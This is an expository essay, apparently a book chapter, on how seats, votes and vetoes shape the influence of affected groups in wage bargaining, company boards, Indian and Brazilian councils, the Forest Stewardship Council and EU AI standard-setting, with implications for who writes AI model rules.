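Mancur Olson, who explained why small groups organise more easily than large ones, also argued that large groups do less damage once they are organised. Suppose a union's wage claim would gain its members €10 million and cost the whole country €30 million in higher prices and lost jobs. If the members bear 2 per cent of that cost, they lose €0.6 million and come out well ahead. If they bear half of it, they lose €15 million and would do better to drop the claim. In general, a claim pays when

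G > s × C

where G is the group's gain, C is the cost to the whole country and s is the share of the cost that falls on the group. In this example, restraint pays once the members bear more than a third of the cost.

The Swedish economist Lars Calmfors collected the costs that economists had identified in a survey for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Calmfors (1993), in *Centralisation of Wage Bargaining and Macroeconomic Performance*, lists seven ways in which one group's pay rise can hurt others:

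- Consumers pay higher prices.
- Firms that use the group's products as materials face higher costs, and may produce less and employ fewer people.
- Taxpayers pay for the unemployment benefits of workers who lose their jobs.
- Unemployed people elsewhere have more competitors for each vacancy.
- Firms invest less, which harms future workers who have no say in today's negotiations.
- Other workers feel worse off by comparison.
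- Other employers find it harder to recruit, keep and motivate staff.

A union that negotiates for one factory can ignore nearly all of these costs, but a federation that negotiates for most of the country's workers has to consider them because its members are also the consumers, the taxpayers and many of the people looking for work.

### The hump

In 1988 Calmfors and the British economist John Driffill challenged the implication that broader bargaining is always better. They argued that wage bargaining worked well when it was very broad or very narrow, and worst in between, when unions negotiated for a whole industry. In their view, a graph of wages against the breadth of bargaining has a hump in the middle.

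The reason is competition. If workers at a single steel firm win a 5 per cent pay rise, their employer cannot charge more than its rivals, so it loses orders and cuts jobs. The union limits its demands because it fears this. If every steelworker in the country gets 5 per cent, all the steel firms face the same higher wage bill, so they can all raise their prices, perhaps by 3 per cent. Wages then rise only about 2 per cent relative to the price of steel, and few jobs disappear. Steelworkers spend little of their pay on steel, so they keep nearly all of the 5 per cent, and both the union and the employers have less reason to hold back.

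If every worker in every industry gets a 5 per cent raise, all prices rise and the advantage disappears. Workers pay the higher prices themselves, so they can become 5 per cent better off only if labour becomes 5 per cent more expensive for employers in real terms, as at the single firm. A national federation also has to consider the other costs on Calmfors's list, which give it further reasons for restraint.

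The argument assumes a country without foreign trade. Calmfors explains that imports flatten the hump, because a domestic steel industry that raises its prices loses customers to foreign producers. Trade also weakens restraint at the national level, since the price of imported goods does not rise with domestic wages.

The model is about wages, so it applies only loosely to other rules. But it is a reason to be careful with seats for a whole profession or industry. If one hospital's radiologists insisted on checking every scan that an AI system had read, the hospital could lose patients to a cheaper one. If a national association of radiologists got the same rule into a standard, no hospital could undercut the others, and patients and insurers would pay for the extra checks. The members of a federation of all health workers and patients would bear more of that cost.

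### The record of broad bargaining

In the early 1980s several economists reported that countries with centralised wage bargaining, such as Austria and the Nordic countries, had more restrained wages and lower unemployment. But Calmfors and Driffill found that countries with highly decentralised bargaining, such as the United States, had also done fairly well. Later researchers argued that the pattern also depended on how a country's central bank responded to wage rises.

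Calmfors concluded in 1993 that centralised wage bargaining helps to restrain the general level of wages but makes it harder for pay in one trade or region to rise or fall relative to others. A country hit by a rise in world oil prices may therefore benefit from a single national deal, while many local deals may work better where one industry is shrinking and another needs workers.

Economists then began to pay more attention to coordination, the extent to which separate negotiators take account of one another. In Germany, other industries have often followed the pay settlement in metalworking without any national contract. The OECD returned to the subject in 2018 and 2019 and found that countries with coordinated bargaining tended to have less wage inequality and higher employment, including among women, young people and low-skilled workers, than countries where each firm bargained alone.

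Such comparisons involve a few dozen countries that differ in many other ways, so they can't show that coordination caused the good results. A recent study of 18 rich economies by Jäger, Schoefer and Suresh Naidu gives another reason for caution. It found that wages were much more equal in countries where union contracts covered more workers (reported in Jäger and Schoefer, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, 2026). But the contracts' direct effect on individual workers' pay was too small to explain the whole difference between countries. Indirect effects on other workers may explain the rest, or the more equal countries may have differed in some other way.

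A second objection is that even a very large union federation leaves people out. In the 1980s the economists Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower distinguished between insiders, who have secure jobs, and outsiders, who are unemployed or move between temporary jobs. Insiders elect union leaders, so leaders may push wages above the level at which firms would hire outsiders. The unemployed are then harmed by a bargain in which nobody represented them. The OECD's findings on women and young people count against the idea that coordinated bargaining generally shuts outsiders out, but they are averages, so some groups may still have lost out.

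The same difficulty would arise with AI rules. A union of staff translators could ask a rule-making body to require that a qualified human check every machine translation of a medical document. The rule would protect its members' jobs and perhaps some patients. A recent graduate hoping to start a cheap AI-assisted service for migrants would have no voice in the union, and neither would the migrants.

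### Worker seats on German company boards

A change in German company law came close to isolating the effect of a seat, which country comparisons cannot do. Large German companies have an executive board of managers who run the business and a supervisory board that appoints them, monitors them, sets their pay and can dismiss them. The supervisory board also has a say in big decisions such as major investments. From 1952, German stock corporations, even small ones, generally had to let their workers elect a third of the supervisory board.

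In 1994 the government wanted to abolish this duty for all stock corporations with up to 500 employees, and the opposition wanted to keep it. At the last minute they agreed that companies founded before 10 August 1994 had to keep the worker seats, while newer ones could not have them unless they grew beyond 500 employees. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compares companies founded in the two years before the cut-off with those founded in the two years after.

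The older companies might have paid differently because they were older. To check this, Jäger and colleagues made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. They also found no signs that founders had delayed registering their companies or chosen another legal form to avoid the seats. Founders had little chance to do so, since parliament passed the law within weeks of the compromise.

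The seats had no detectable effect on pay. Estimates adjusted for the kinds of workers each company employed ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 per cent higher wages, too little to distinguish from zero. The main comparison ruled out an effect above 4 per cent. By contrast, unionised American workers typically earn 10 to 20 per cent more than similar non-union workers. The seats also did not change how equally companies paid their staff, how much of a productive company's extra income went to workers, or how often people left.

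The evidence did not support critics of worker seats either. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with power over a company would use up its assets and scare away investors. Jäger and colleagues found that companies with worker seats had, if anything, more capital, and that each worker produced between 2 and 8 per cent more, though these estimates were imprecise.

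Few of these companies ever passed 500 employees, so the results may not hold for a company as large as Volkswagen. The results also mostly concern money. A worker on the board might have stopped a humiliating form of surveillance without changing anybody's wages, and the study would have missed this unless it affected how long people stayed.

Research in other countries has found similar results. In Finland, a 1991 law gave workers a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees, but let each company and its workers negotiate the form. Jäger and Schoefer report small gains in pay there and larger ones in productivity. They say recent work on large French companies, which had to add worker directors in 2015, found much the same, even though French unions and employers get on much worse than German ones. An analysis of ten major reforms in 14 European democracies between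 1960 and 2019 found no significant effect on national wage growth or on workers' share of income, though its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

Jäger and Schoefer offer three explanations. Workers nearly always have a minority of the votes, so shareholders can overrule them. Many European companies already listen to their staff informally, so a seat adds little. And unions, labour laws and industry-wide contracts may already have solved the problems that a seat would address. The second and third explanations apply poorly to AI companies' rules for their models, because most people affected by those rules have no union at the company and no informal access to its managers.

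The Finnish arrangements mostly let workers learn about plans and comment on them, without giving them much formal power, and companies seem to have become more productive. This is encouraging for people who want seats mainly to improve information. It also fits the earlier conclusion that the argument from knowledge supports a right to see and discuss drafts more strongly than a right to vote.

### Women at the head of Indian village councils

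Village councils in India decide where to put wells, roads and other local works. Each serves about 10,000 people in several villages, and its elected members choose a head from among themselves. A constitutional amendment that took effect in 1993 required states to reserve a third of council seats and a third of the headships for women.

West Bengal at first reserved only ordinary council seats for women. After the 1993 election women held 36 per cent of these seats, but only 196 of 3,324 councils chose a woman as head. People considered the reform a disappointment because the head was the only member with real power. In 1998 the state reserved headships as well. Officials listed the councils by an old administrative number and reserved the headship of every third one, so the councils required to have a woman as head were selected at random.

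Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, used this lottery. They surveyed 161 councils in one district of West Bengal, 54 of which had a reserved headship, and later 100 places in a poorer district of Rajasthan, 40 of them reserved. To find out what women and men wanted, they recorded the requests that each had brought to the council in the previous six months. Bringing a request took some effort, so the requests were probably a better guide than survey answers.

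In both districts, women asked about drinking water more often than men did, because women fetched it. Women in West Bengal earned money building roads and asked about them more often than men did. In Rajasthan, men asked about roads more often, because they travelled a long way to find work and women did not. The table compares these requests, as a share of all requests for public works, with what the councils then did.

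| | Women's requests | Men's requests | Result with a reserved headship | Result without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, West Bengal | 31% | 17% | 23.8 new or repaired sources per village | 14.7 |
| Water, Rajasthan | 54% | 43% | 7.3 new or repaired sources per village | 4.7 |
| Roads, West Bengal | 31% | 25% | 41% of villages with good roads | 23% |
| Roads, Rajasthan | 13% | 23% | 90% of villages with good roads | 98% |

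The road results are the most persuasive. Councils with a reserved headship had better roads in the district where women wanted them more than men did, and worse roads in the district where men wanted them more. If women had simply been more energetic or more honest leaders, roads should have improved in both. Irrigation in West Bengal did not fit the pattern. Men asked for it far more often than women, but councils with a reserved headship built only slightly less of it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

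The women who became heads were poorer, less educated and less experienced than the other heads, and 43 per cent said that their husbands helped them. Chattopadhyay and Duflo accept that there was some basis for the fear that the husbands were really in charge. But the councils moved their spending towards what women wanted, which councils run by husbands would have been unlikely to do. The results also stayed the same when the researchers accounted for the heads' education, wealth and experience.

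The women heads were no more responsive than male heads to what women in a particular village had asked for. They served women better because they tended to want the same things. This supports the argument from presence, in which members of a group press its concerns without waiting for instructions. It also shows a limit of the argument, since a woman whose needs differed from the head's gained less.

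Reserving posts for women did not quickly remove the need for reservations. At the second election in Rajasthan, women won only one of the 60 headships in the study that were open to everyone, and the winner had not held a reserved post before.

### Policy councils in Brazil

Brazil has given seats to affected groups on a much larger scale. Its cities and towns have nearly 60,000 policy councils on subjects such as health, housing and children's rights. Officials usually hold half the seats, and community associations, social movements, charities and unions share the rest. About 300,000 citizens have won election to the councils. Members can propose policies and must approve a yearly report on whether the local government has followed the rules, but officials have the final say on policy.

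In *Democracy at Work*, Touchton, Sugiyama and Wampler (2017) tested whether these councils were linked to fewer infant deaths, using yearly figures from 2006 to 2013 for Brazil's roughly 5,570 municipalities. Nearly every municipality had a health council by 2013, because having one brought federal money. The researchers therefore concentrated on six types of council that brought none, covering women, children's rights, food security, sanitation, women's health and urban policy. Municipalities tended to have all six or hardly any.

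Infant mortality was lower in municipalities with all six, after allowing for health spending, low-paid workers' wages, the mayor's party and the coverage of two large federal programmes. Touchton and colleagues put the difference at 1.62 deaths per 1,000 births and estimate that the councils saved about 380 lives a year. They describe the difference as a 14 per cent reduction, but it is only about 8 per cent of the average rate they report, 21 per 1,000, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

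There was no such link for councils that came with federal money, or for how often a health council met. Touchton and colleagues suggest that councils imposed from above work less well than ones that local people wanted. A mayor can set up a council to collect a grant and then ignore the council.

This is weaker evidence than the Indian lottery because nobody assigned the councils at random. Voluntary councils tend to appear when a reforming mayor and active local groups work together, and such a mayor might also have hired better nurses. The study compares each municipality with itself over time, which removes permanent differences such as climate or history but cannot fully remove the effect of a new mayor who improved several things at once.

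An example from the small town of Pau Brasil suggests how organised groups might make a difference. A local association discovered that 200 families had not received cash payments they were entitled to. It checked public records, wrote to politicians and asked prosecutors to investigate. The town later invited the association's leader to join the council that monitored the programme. The association had shown it could cause trouble before it got the seat, and could presumably do so again if officials ignored its representative.

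### Why the results differ

The three studies measured different things in different countries, so they can't show which feature of a seat matters most. Still, differences between the seats probably explain much of the contrast.

| | German boards | Indian headships | Brazil's voluntary councils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of places | One third | The top post | Usually half |
| Power over money | Indirect; the board does not set wages | Leads the body that divides the local budget | Reviews spending; officials decide |
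| Organised backing | Unions and works councils | Little needed; the law guaranteed the post | Active local groups, often a friendly mayor |
| Result | No detectable effect on pay | More spending on what women asked for | Fewer infant deaths, cause uncertain |

Power over the budget seems especially important. An Indian council head could choose a well instead of a road without asking anyone for more money. Higher wages for German workers would have had to come from money that otherwise went to the company, and its owners held two-thirds of the seats. Jäger and colleagues point out that even theories in which a minority has real influence limit it to matters the majority cares little about, and owners care about wages. German worker directors also have a legal duty to the company and usually vote with the shareholders.

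The number of seats matters less if the most powerful post is not among them, as in West Bengal between 1993 and 1998. But equal numbers may help when a group does have something to gain. An older study by Jan Svejnar found that wages in German mining and steel rose by 6 per cent after a 1951 law gave workers in those industries half the seats. The study used average wages for whole industries, so other changes in mining and steel may explain part of the rise.

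Organised backing seems to matter most where the seat carries little power. The Indian headship had enough power that an inexperienced woman with few allies could use it. A Brazilian council member could only recommend and object, so needed people outside the council who would notice if officials did nothing.

On this evidence, a union with one vote alongside the staff who approve a company's model specification would be in much the same position as a German worker director. It might well change rules the company has no strong view on, such as how a model answers someone who asks how to join a union. It would probably lose votes on rules that would cost the company a lot of money, such as a rule against helping employers monitor their staff.

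### What unions have asked of AI rule-makers

Unions have mostly asked for laws and bargaining rights, and less often for seats. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, published AI priorities that included stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses at work and a permanent role for workers in AI research and development. The same month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people. European unions, which also take part in writing AI standards, wanted an EU law on software that manages workers. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose one, but the Commission does not have to agree.

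Unions did better where they could withhold something companies needed. American video game performers went on strike in July 2024, largely over AI, and approved a new contract a year later. It requires companies to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica of that performer. The performers had no seat on any body that writes AI rules, but the companies needed their voices and movements.

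Workers also made progress at the ILO, where they have votes. In June 2025 its conference held a first discussion of rules for people who find work through apps, including rules on the automated systems that assign jobs and suspend accounts. Employers wanted a recommendation, which is not binding. Workers wanted a convention as well, and enough governments sided with them for the conference to choose both. The conference left much of the wording to a second discussion in 2026.

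Parents have also obtained rules without having seats. In September 2025 three parents told a US Senate hearing how they believed chatbots had harmed their children, two of whom had died. A month later California passed a law that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that child-safety groups had supported.

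None of these campaigns gave a union or a parents' group a place among the people who write a company's model specification.

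## Votes, vetoes and separate chambers

If nurses, teachers, parents and disabled users had seats on a body that writes rules for AI models, their influence would depend on how many votes a decision needed, who voted together and who could block a decision alone.

### Counting swings

In 1965 John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, examined the board that governed Nassau County, New York. Its six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. A decision needed 58 of the 115 votes. Any two of the three largest members could reach 58 together, while one of them with all three smaller members had 56 at most. The member with 21 votes, 18 per cent of the total, could therefore never change a result.

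Banzhaf measured power by counting swings. A member has a swing when a coalition would lose without that member's votes and win with them. The Banzhaf index is a member's share of all the swings:

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

where ηᵢ is the number of swings that member *i* has and *n* is the number of members.

In a hypothetical 15-seat AI standards committee, a rule needs 8 votes to pass. Developers hold 7 seats and always vote together. Nurses, teachers, parents and disabled users have 2 seats each, and each pair votes together. The four groups can split for and against a rule in 16 ways, and the developers' votes decide the outcome in 14 of them. Their votes make no difference when no group supports the rule, because 7 votes are too few, or when all four groups support it, because those 8 votes are enough. Each of the four groups decides the outcome in only two cases: when the developers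 are the rule's only other supporters, and when the other three groups support it but the developers don't.

That makes 14 + (4 × 2) = 22 swings. The developers have 14 of them, or 64 per cent of the power, with 47 per cent of the seats. Each of the other groups has 9 per cent of the power with 13 per cent of the seats. If the developers gained one more seat, their 8 votes would decide every vote, and the other seven members could still speak but could not change the result by voting.

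Much of the developers' advantage comes from voting together. If all 15 members voted independently, every seat would have equal power and the developers would have 47 per cent of the total. The four groups could also form a bloc of 8 and leave the developers with no power, but nurses, teachers, parents and disabled users probably have less in common with each other than AI companies do.

The index's main weakness is that it treats every line-up as equally likely. If the teachers usually agree with the developers, the 64 per cent figure understates how often the developers will win. Specialties on Medicare's fee committee gained in much the same way from members who did similar work. The index is most useful for comparing voting rules before anyone knows who will side with whom.

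### A veto for every group

A body can prevent one bloc from dominating by putting each group in its own chamber and requiring every chamber to agree. Each of the five groups is then decisive in only one case, when the other four already support the rule, so each has 20 per cent of the voting power however many seats it has.

Requiring everyone to agree makes the groups equal, but it also leaves the weaker ones with fewer swings. The nurses had two under majority voting and now have one. Their share of the power rises only because the developers' swings fall from 14 to one. The committee also finds it much harder to pass a rule. Of the 32 ways in which the five groups can vote, 16 pass a rule under majority voting and only one does when everyone must agree.

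If no new rule passes, the old one stays, so a veto is worth most to whoever likes the existing rule. Suppose the rules allow a companion chatbot to play a romantic partner for 16-year-olds. Parents may want to ban this, but developers can veto the change. If the rules had started with a ban, parents could have used a veto to keep it, and developers would have had to offer them something to lift it. Hong Kong's split count, in which either group of legislators could block the other's motions, also favoured whoever wanted no change. Before giving out vetoes, a body therefore needs to consider which rule will apply if the chambers never agree.

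### The Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has long used separate chambers. It sets forestry standards and lets companies that meet them put its label on wood and paper. Campaigners and companies launched it in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a forest convention at the 1992 Rio summit. It is a multi-stakeholder initiative, meaning a private standard-setting scheme that companies and other groups govern jointly.

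Each FSC member belongs to an economic, environmental or social chamber. According to FSC's *Governance*, each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally within the chamber between the global North and South. A hundred new timber companies could join without increasing the economic chamber's share of the vote.

The members vote on motions at a general assembly, usually every three years. In its rules for the latest one, FSC (2025) sets three conditions for passing a motion:

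- Members with more than half of each chamber's voting power must take part.
- A majority in each chamber must vote in favour.
- Two-thirds of the votes overall must be in favour.

Abstentions count towards the first condition but not the other two. Half of one chamber's votes, which is a sixth of the total, is enough to block a motion. If everyone votes, the northern or southern members of a single chamber can block a motion by voting together, because 50 per cent is not a majority. A motion also fails if too few members of any one chamber vote.

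### The 2022 votes

The most disputed motion at the October 2022 assembly in Bali concerned plantations on land that was once natural forest. FSC had refused to certify such plantations if the forest was converted after 1994. Motion 37 moved the cut-off to 2020, with conditions about remedying past harm. The table gives the share of votes in favour of this and four other motions. The figures come from *Resounding yes motion 37* (2022) by Preferred by Nature, whose executive director welcomed the change, and from *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* by Earthsight, an investigative group that has criticised FSC for years.

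| Motion | Economic | Environmental | Social | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37: later cut-off for conversion | 71% | 90% | 86% | About 83% | Passed |
| 30: compulsory tracking of wood volumes | 46% | 90% | Majority | 74% | Failed |
| 54: certified traders must handle some certified wood | 26% | 93% | Majority | 69% | Failed |
| 5: change of culture at head office | 29% | Majority | Majority | 52% | Failed |
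| 34: new grounds for expelling members | 73% | Minority | Minority | Not given | Failed |

FSC's *Motion passed* (2022) presented the new cut-off as a way to restore millions of hectares of forest. The Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, had campaigned against it, warning that two paper companies, APP and APRIL, could regain the label after clearing more than two million hectares of Indonesian rainforest between them.

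Earthsight points out that the pulp and paper lobby had wanted the change for years. But environmentalists supported the motion more strongly than the economic chamber did, so industry did not outvote them. They may have thought that companies would repair old damage only if it could earn them a certificate. Many of FSC's founding environmental groups had also left by then, so the 90 per cent covers only the members who stayed.

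Some companies had a commercial reason to prefer the old cut-off, because a strict environmental rule can also protect a company's market. Grant Rosoman, a Greenpeace adviser, wrote in Mongabay's *Is the Forest Stewardship Council going to stay fit for purpose* (2017) that paper companies with FSC certificates wanted to keep their competitors from getting them.

The economic chamber alone stopped the motions on tracking and certified traders, both of which had more than two-thirds of the votes overall. Earthsight also describes Motion 5 as vetoed, but it won only 52 per cent overall, well short of two-thirds. Assuming the three chambers' votes counted equally, it would have failed even if a bare majority of the economic chamber had backed it.

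Accounts differ on how the tracking motion failed. Ewan Brown, who works for Kingfisher, the home improvement company that proposed the motion, recalled in an interview with Holst (2025), in *Be brave, be part of the solution*, that the economic chamber had missed its quorum by a few votes. Earthsight reports that the chamber narrowly voted against the motion. Either way, one chamber stopped a proposal that the other two strongly supported.

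Critics of FSC also benefited from a veto. Earthsight says Motion 34 would have let FSC expel members who had signed a letter criticising it. FSC's *Motions Outcome* gives the motion a more neutral title, about clarifying the process and causes for removing a member. Most of the economic chamber supported the motion, but the environmental and social chambers rejected it.

### Bargaining under a veto

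Supporters of vetoes hope they will make people negotiate. Rosoman recalls that FSC's 1996 assembly was a disaster, and that members then learned to work out motions across chambers before the next assembly in 1999. At the 2017 assembly, a motion to help small forest owners and communities passed unanimously. But Rosoman also saw economic members vote down other motions as a bloc, including one on publishing maps of certified forests. They gave no explanation and had not joined the earlier negotiations. Rosoman was not neutral, but the 2022 figures show a similar split between the chambers.

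*FSC General Assembly 2025* (Robinson, 2025) reports that members at the Panama assembly passed 16 of 42 motions, rejected 20 and did not vote on six. Kingfisher's tracking proposal passed after Kingfisher rewrote it to address concerns about cost, data security and access to technology. FSC will first assess the proposed system, then write a plan for introducing it by 2030. The veto may have led to a better design, especially for small producers, but it also turned a requirement into a study and a plan. If FSC meets the 2030 target, the system will arrive eight years after the first vote.

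Another motion ended a dispute of more than ten years over logging in large forests without roads or settlements. Joeri Zwerts, a biologist and individual member of the environmental chamber, proposed allowing it under conditions that include monitoring wildlife. Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests* reports that Zwerts spent six months discussing the text with Indigenous peoples, unions, governments and environmental groups, and was still adjusting it at the assembly. The need for every chamber's support encouraged this work, but it had also helped to prolong the dispute.

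Existing chambers can also use their votes to keep out a new one. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists a proposal for a fourth, Indigenous chamber. FSC drafted an exception to its ban on new motions during the assembly so that members could submit this one (*Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure*, 2025), but the proposal is not among the 16 that FSC (2025) reports as passed. If all four chambers had received equal shares, each existing chamber's share of the votes would have fallen from a third to a quarter, so its members had a reason to oppose the proposal whatever they thought of Indigenous representation.

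Indigenous peoples can still join the existing chambers, and FSC has a permanent committee of Indigenous representatives from different regions. But FSC's *Justice not charity* (2025) accepts that cultural, linguistic and systemic barriers still keep them from engaging fully. An AI body with fixed chambers could have the same difficulty when a new group, such as people who depend on AI carers, asked for a place.

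### FSC's defence

FSC says many campaign groups regard its equal chambers as the gold standard. The scheme is voluntary, and by Robinson's count its certificates now cover more than 160 million hectares of forest. According to Timberbiz, FSC responded to a critical Greenpeace report by saying that it had never claimed certification alone could stop deforestation, and that it had corrected flaws when others found them. Lesprom's *FSC defends integrity amid criticism, cites blockchain tracing and 2024 Eurasia probe* reports that FSC blocked four certificate holders after checking birch plywood supplies.

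Zwerts's research offers better evidence that the standards do some good. The study, published in *Nature*, found that FSC certification benefited large mammals such as gorillas and elephants in forests in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. This supports the rules FSC's members agreed on, but it cannot show whether a body with different voting rules would have agreed on better ones.

FSC's critics are right that equal votes in the assembly did not give the chambers equal money, staff or alternatives outside it. A timber company that dislikes FSC's rules can use a competing label, such as the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, and FSC then loses the company's fees and its influence over the company. An environmental group can also leave, but it then loses its vote, and the remaining members may find it easier to agree without it. FERN, a European forest campaign group, left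 in 2011, and Greenpeace International left in 2018. FSC brought companies and campaigners together to write demanding standards, but it has not transformed commercial forestry or stopped tropical deforestation.

### MSI Integrity's review of 40 initiatives

FSC gives non-business members more formal power than many similar schemes. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies or governments, on subjects from palm oil to freedom of expression online. Almost all included both industry and civil society (charities, campaign groups and similar organisations) in their main decision-making body. Only 13 per cent included members of affected populations, such as farm workers or families living near a mine, and none gave them a majority.

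The review drew on ten years of work. MSI Integrity reports that it interviewed hundreds of people, analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures and observed meetings. It also invited all 40 initiatives to check its data.

*The New Regulators?* (MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, 2017), an earlier version, explains the counting in more detail. Two researchers separately recorded what each of 45 initiatives published about itself, and a third resolved any differences. Affected people had places in six of the 44 initiatives with usable information. In 17 of 43 initiatives, one group had at least twice as many representatives as any other. Civil society was the largest group in 18 initiatives and industry in 16.

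Campaign groups often had many seats when the people they campaigned for had none. MSI Integrity argues that these groups are poor substitutes for the people affected, because they have less money than companies, disagree among themselves and usually need companies' support to pass a reform. It also argues that majority and consensus rules can favour the status quo, because opponents can block a reform by withholding the votes it needs.

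MSI Integrity concludes that such initiatives are useful for learning and building trust but have failed to protect human rights, and that governments need to regulate as well. It is a human rights organisation and applied a demanding test. Its figures on seats can't show that adding affected people would have improved the results, because the review did not compare initiatives with and without them, and too few included them for a comparison to prove much.

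### Six categories in ISO 26000

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) used a different arrangement for ISO 26000, its 2010 guidance on social responsibility. It divided the drafters into six categories: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and a mixed group for services, support, research and others. A country's standards body could send one expert from each category. About 450 experts from 99 countries took part.

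The categories had no fixed shares of a vote. The experts worked by consensus, which ISO defines as the absence of sustained opposition on important points from any major interest. FSC defines consensus in much the same words but then expresses it as percentages. Under ISO's definition, the people running the meeting must judge whether an objection is serious enough to hold up the text. This makes it harder for a small group to block the text, but it gives the chair a lot of power.

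The experts also lost control at the final stage, when national standards bodies voted, one vote per country. A union expert could delay a paragraph during drafting but could not vote on the finished document. More than 90 per cent of the participating national bodies approved it.

ISO 26000 recommends good practice and contains no requirements that an inspector could certify a company against. ISO had chosen this form before the experts began, so it did not result from their search for consensus. The form probably made consensus easier, though, because a company could accept a sentence it disliked and later ignore it. A committee writing binding AI rules would probably face much more determined opposition.

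### Patients without a vote in Germany

Germany's Federal Joint Committee decides which treatments public health insurance covers for about nine in ten people in the country. It has 13 voting members: five from the insurers, five from hospitals, doctors and dentists, and three impartial members, including the chair. Patient and disability organisations choose up to five more people, who may speak and propose topics but may not vote. Consumer and union organisations are in a similar position on the committees that write European standards.

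Most decisions need seven votes. If the insurers vote together and so do the providers, each side has 8 swings and each impartial member has 4. The three impartial members together have 12 of the 28 swings, or 43 per cent of the voting power, but only 23 per cent of the votes. When insurers and providers disagree, patient representatives can affect the outcome by persuading the impartial members.

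Giving the patients five votes would change this balance. A majority would be 10 of 18, which any two of the three large groups could reach together, while one large group and all three impartial members would have only 8. If each group voted as a bloc, the patients, insurers and providers would each have a third of the power and the impartial members would have none. Patients would gain a lot, but they could also agree with providers to fund an expensive treatment of doubtful value, and everyone who pays insurance contributions would bear the cost.

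The right to propose topics already gives patients some influence. In 2014 their representatives asked the committee to assess liposuction for lipoedema, a painful build-up of fat that mainly affects women. The committee decided the evidence was too weak and arranged a clinical trial. In 2019, after the health minister threatened to step in, it temporarily approved the operation for the most severe stage of the disease. It extended coverage to every stage in 2025, after the trial produced results. Without the patients' request, the committee might not have examined the question at all.

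An AI company could give users a similar right without giving up any votes. For example, an organisation of disabled users could require the staff who approve the model specification to test a rule that the organisation considered harmful, publish the results and vote on whether to keep the rule.

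## Stakeholder seats in European AI standards

Like German patient representatives, trade unions and consumer groups have a right to take part in writing Europe's AI standards but no vote. The AI Act requires companies to reduce the risks of a high-risk system to an acceptable level but does not define that level. A few sentences in a harmonised standard on bias could therefore determine how most companies test software that screens job applicants.

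Two private organisations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology), are writing these standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to work on AI.

### From request to citation

The process begins when the European Commission sends a request for standards. It sent its first one for AI in May 2023, before the AI Act became law, and an amended one in 2025. The Commission described the later steps in February 2026, in reply to questions from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

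Experts in JTC 21's five working groups write the drafts and try to reach consensus. At this stage they speak for themselves and their employers, not their countries. According to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a draft often starts with only an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first text. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes Shrishak in its investigation *Bias baked in*.

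National delegations make the strategic decisions and vote on the drafts. Each national standards body has an AI committee, known as a mirror committee, which agrees on the position that the country's delegation must put forward. Anyone in a member country can later comment on a draft during a Public Enquiry, even if they do not belong to the national body.

| Step | What happens | Who decides | What unions and consumer groups can do |
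|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission lists the legal requirements that need standards | The Commission | Give their views beforehand |
| Drafting | Experts write the text in working groups | The experts, by consensus | Write, object and sometimes lead a group |
| Committee ballots | Delegations settle strategy and vote on drafts | National delegations | Speak |
| Commission check | Officials assess whether the draft could support the AI Act | The Commission | No formal role |
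| Public Enquiry | The public comments and national bodies vote | National standards bodies | Comment |
| Formal Vote | National bodies approve or reject the final text | National standards bodies | No vote |
| Citation | The Commission assesses the standard and publishes a reference to it | The Commission | No formal role |

The European Parliament or a member state can object after citation, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

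Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They have no vote either, but the other members have a strong reason to listen to them because the Commission can refuse to cite the finished standard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail and how the standards fitted together. The Commission says it may not interfere in technical content that satisfies the law. Still, its power to refuse citation works much like a veto, and consumer groups have no similar power.

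### The four funded organisations

A 2012 EU regulation requires the standards organisations to include the interests of small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in their work. One organisation, partly funded by the EU, represents each interest. Officials call these four "Annex III organisations", after the part of the regulation that sets the conditions they must meet. The Commission gave the Ombudsman details of their roles and average yearly grants.

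| Organisation | Interest | Role in JTC 21 | Average yearly grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | Leads the working group on operational aspects | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group; co-chairs the task group on inclusiveness | €1.37 million |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | Environment | Mostly monitors the work | €833,000 |
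| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness; active in several working groups | €366,000 |

These grants have to cover all of the organisations' standards work, not only their work on AI. The Commission's 2025 evaluation found that EU money mostly offset the costs of taking part. Corporate Europe Observatory considers the funding often insufficient and tiny compared with the resources of large technology companies. Both could be right, since a grant can pay for one union expert's time and travel while a large company sends four experts.

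The four places are formal seats, because the law names the interests and CEN and CENELEC cannot stop inviting them. Each organisation also chooses its own experts. The organisations get their money from the EU rather than from CEN and CENELEC, so they can criticise the standards bodies without risking their main income. They may find it harder to criticise the Commission, which wants the standards quickly.

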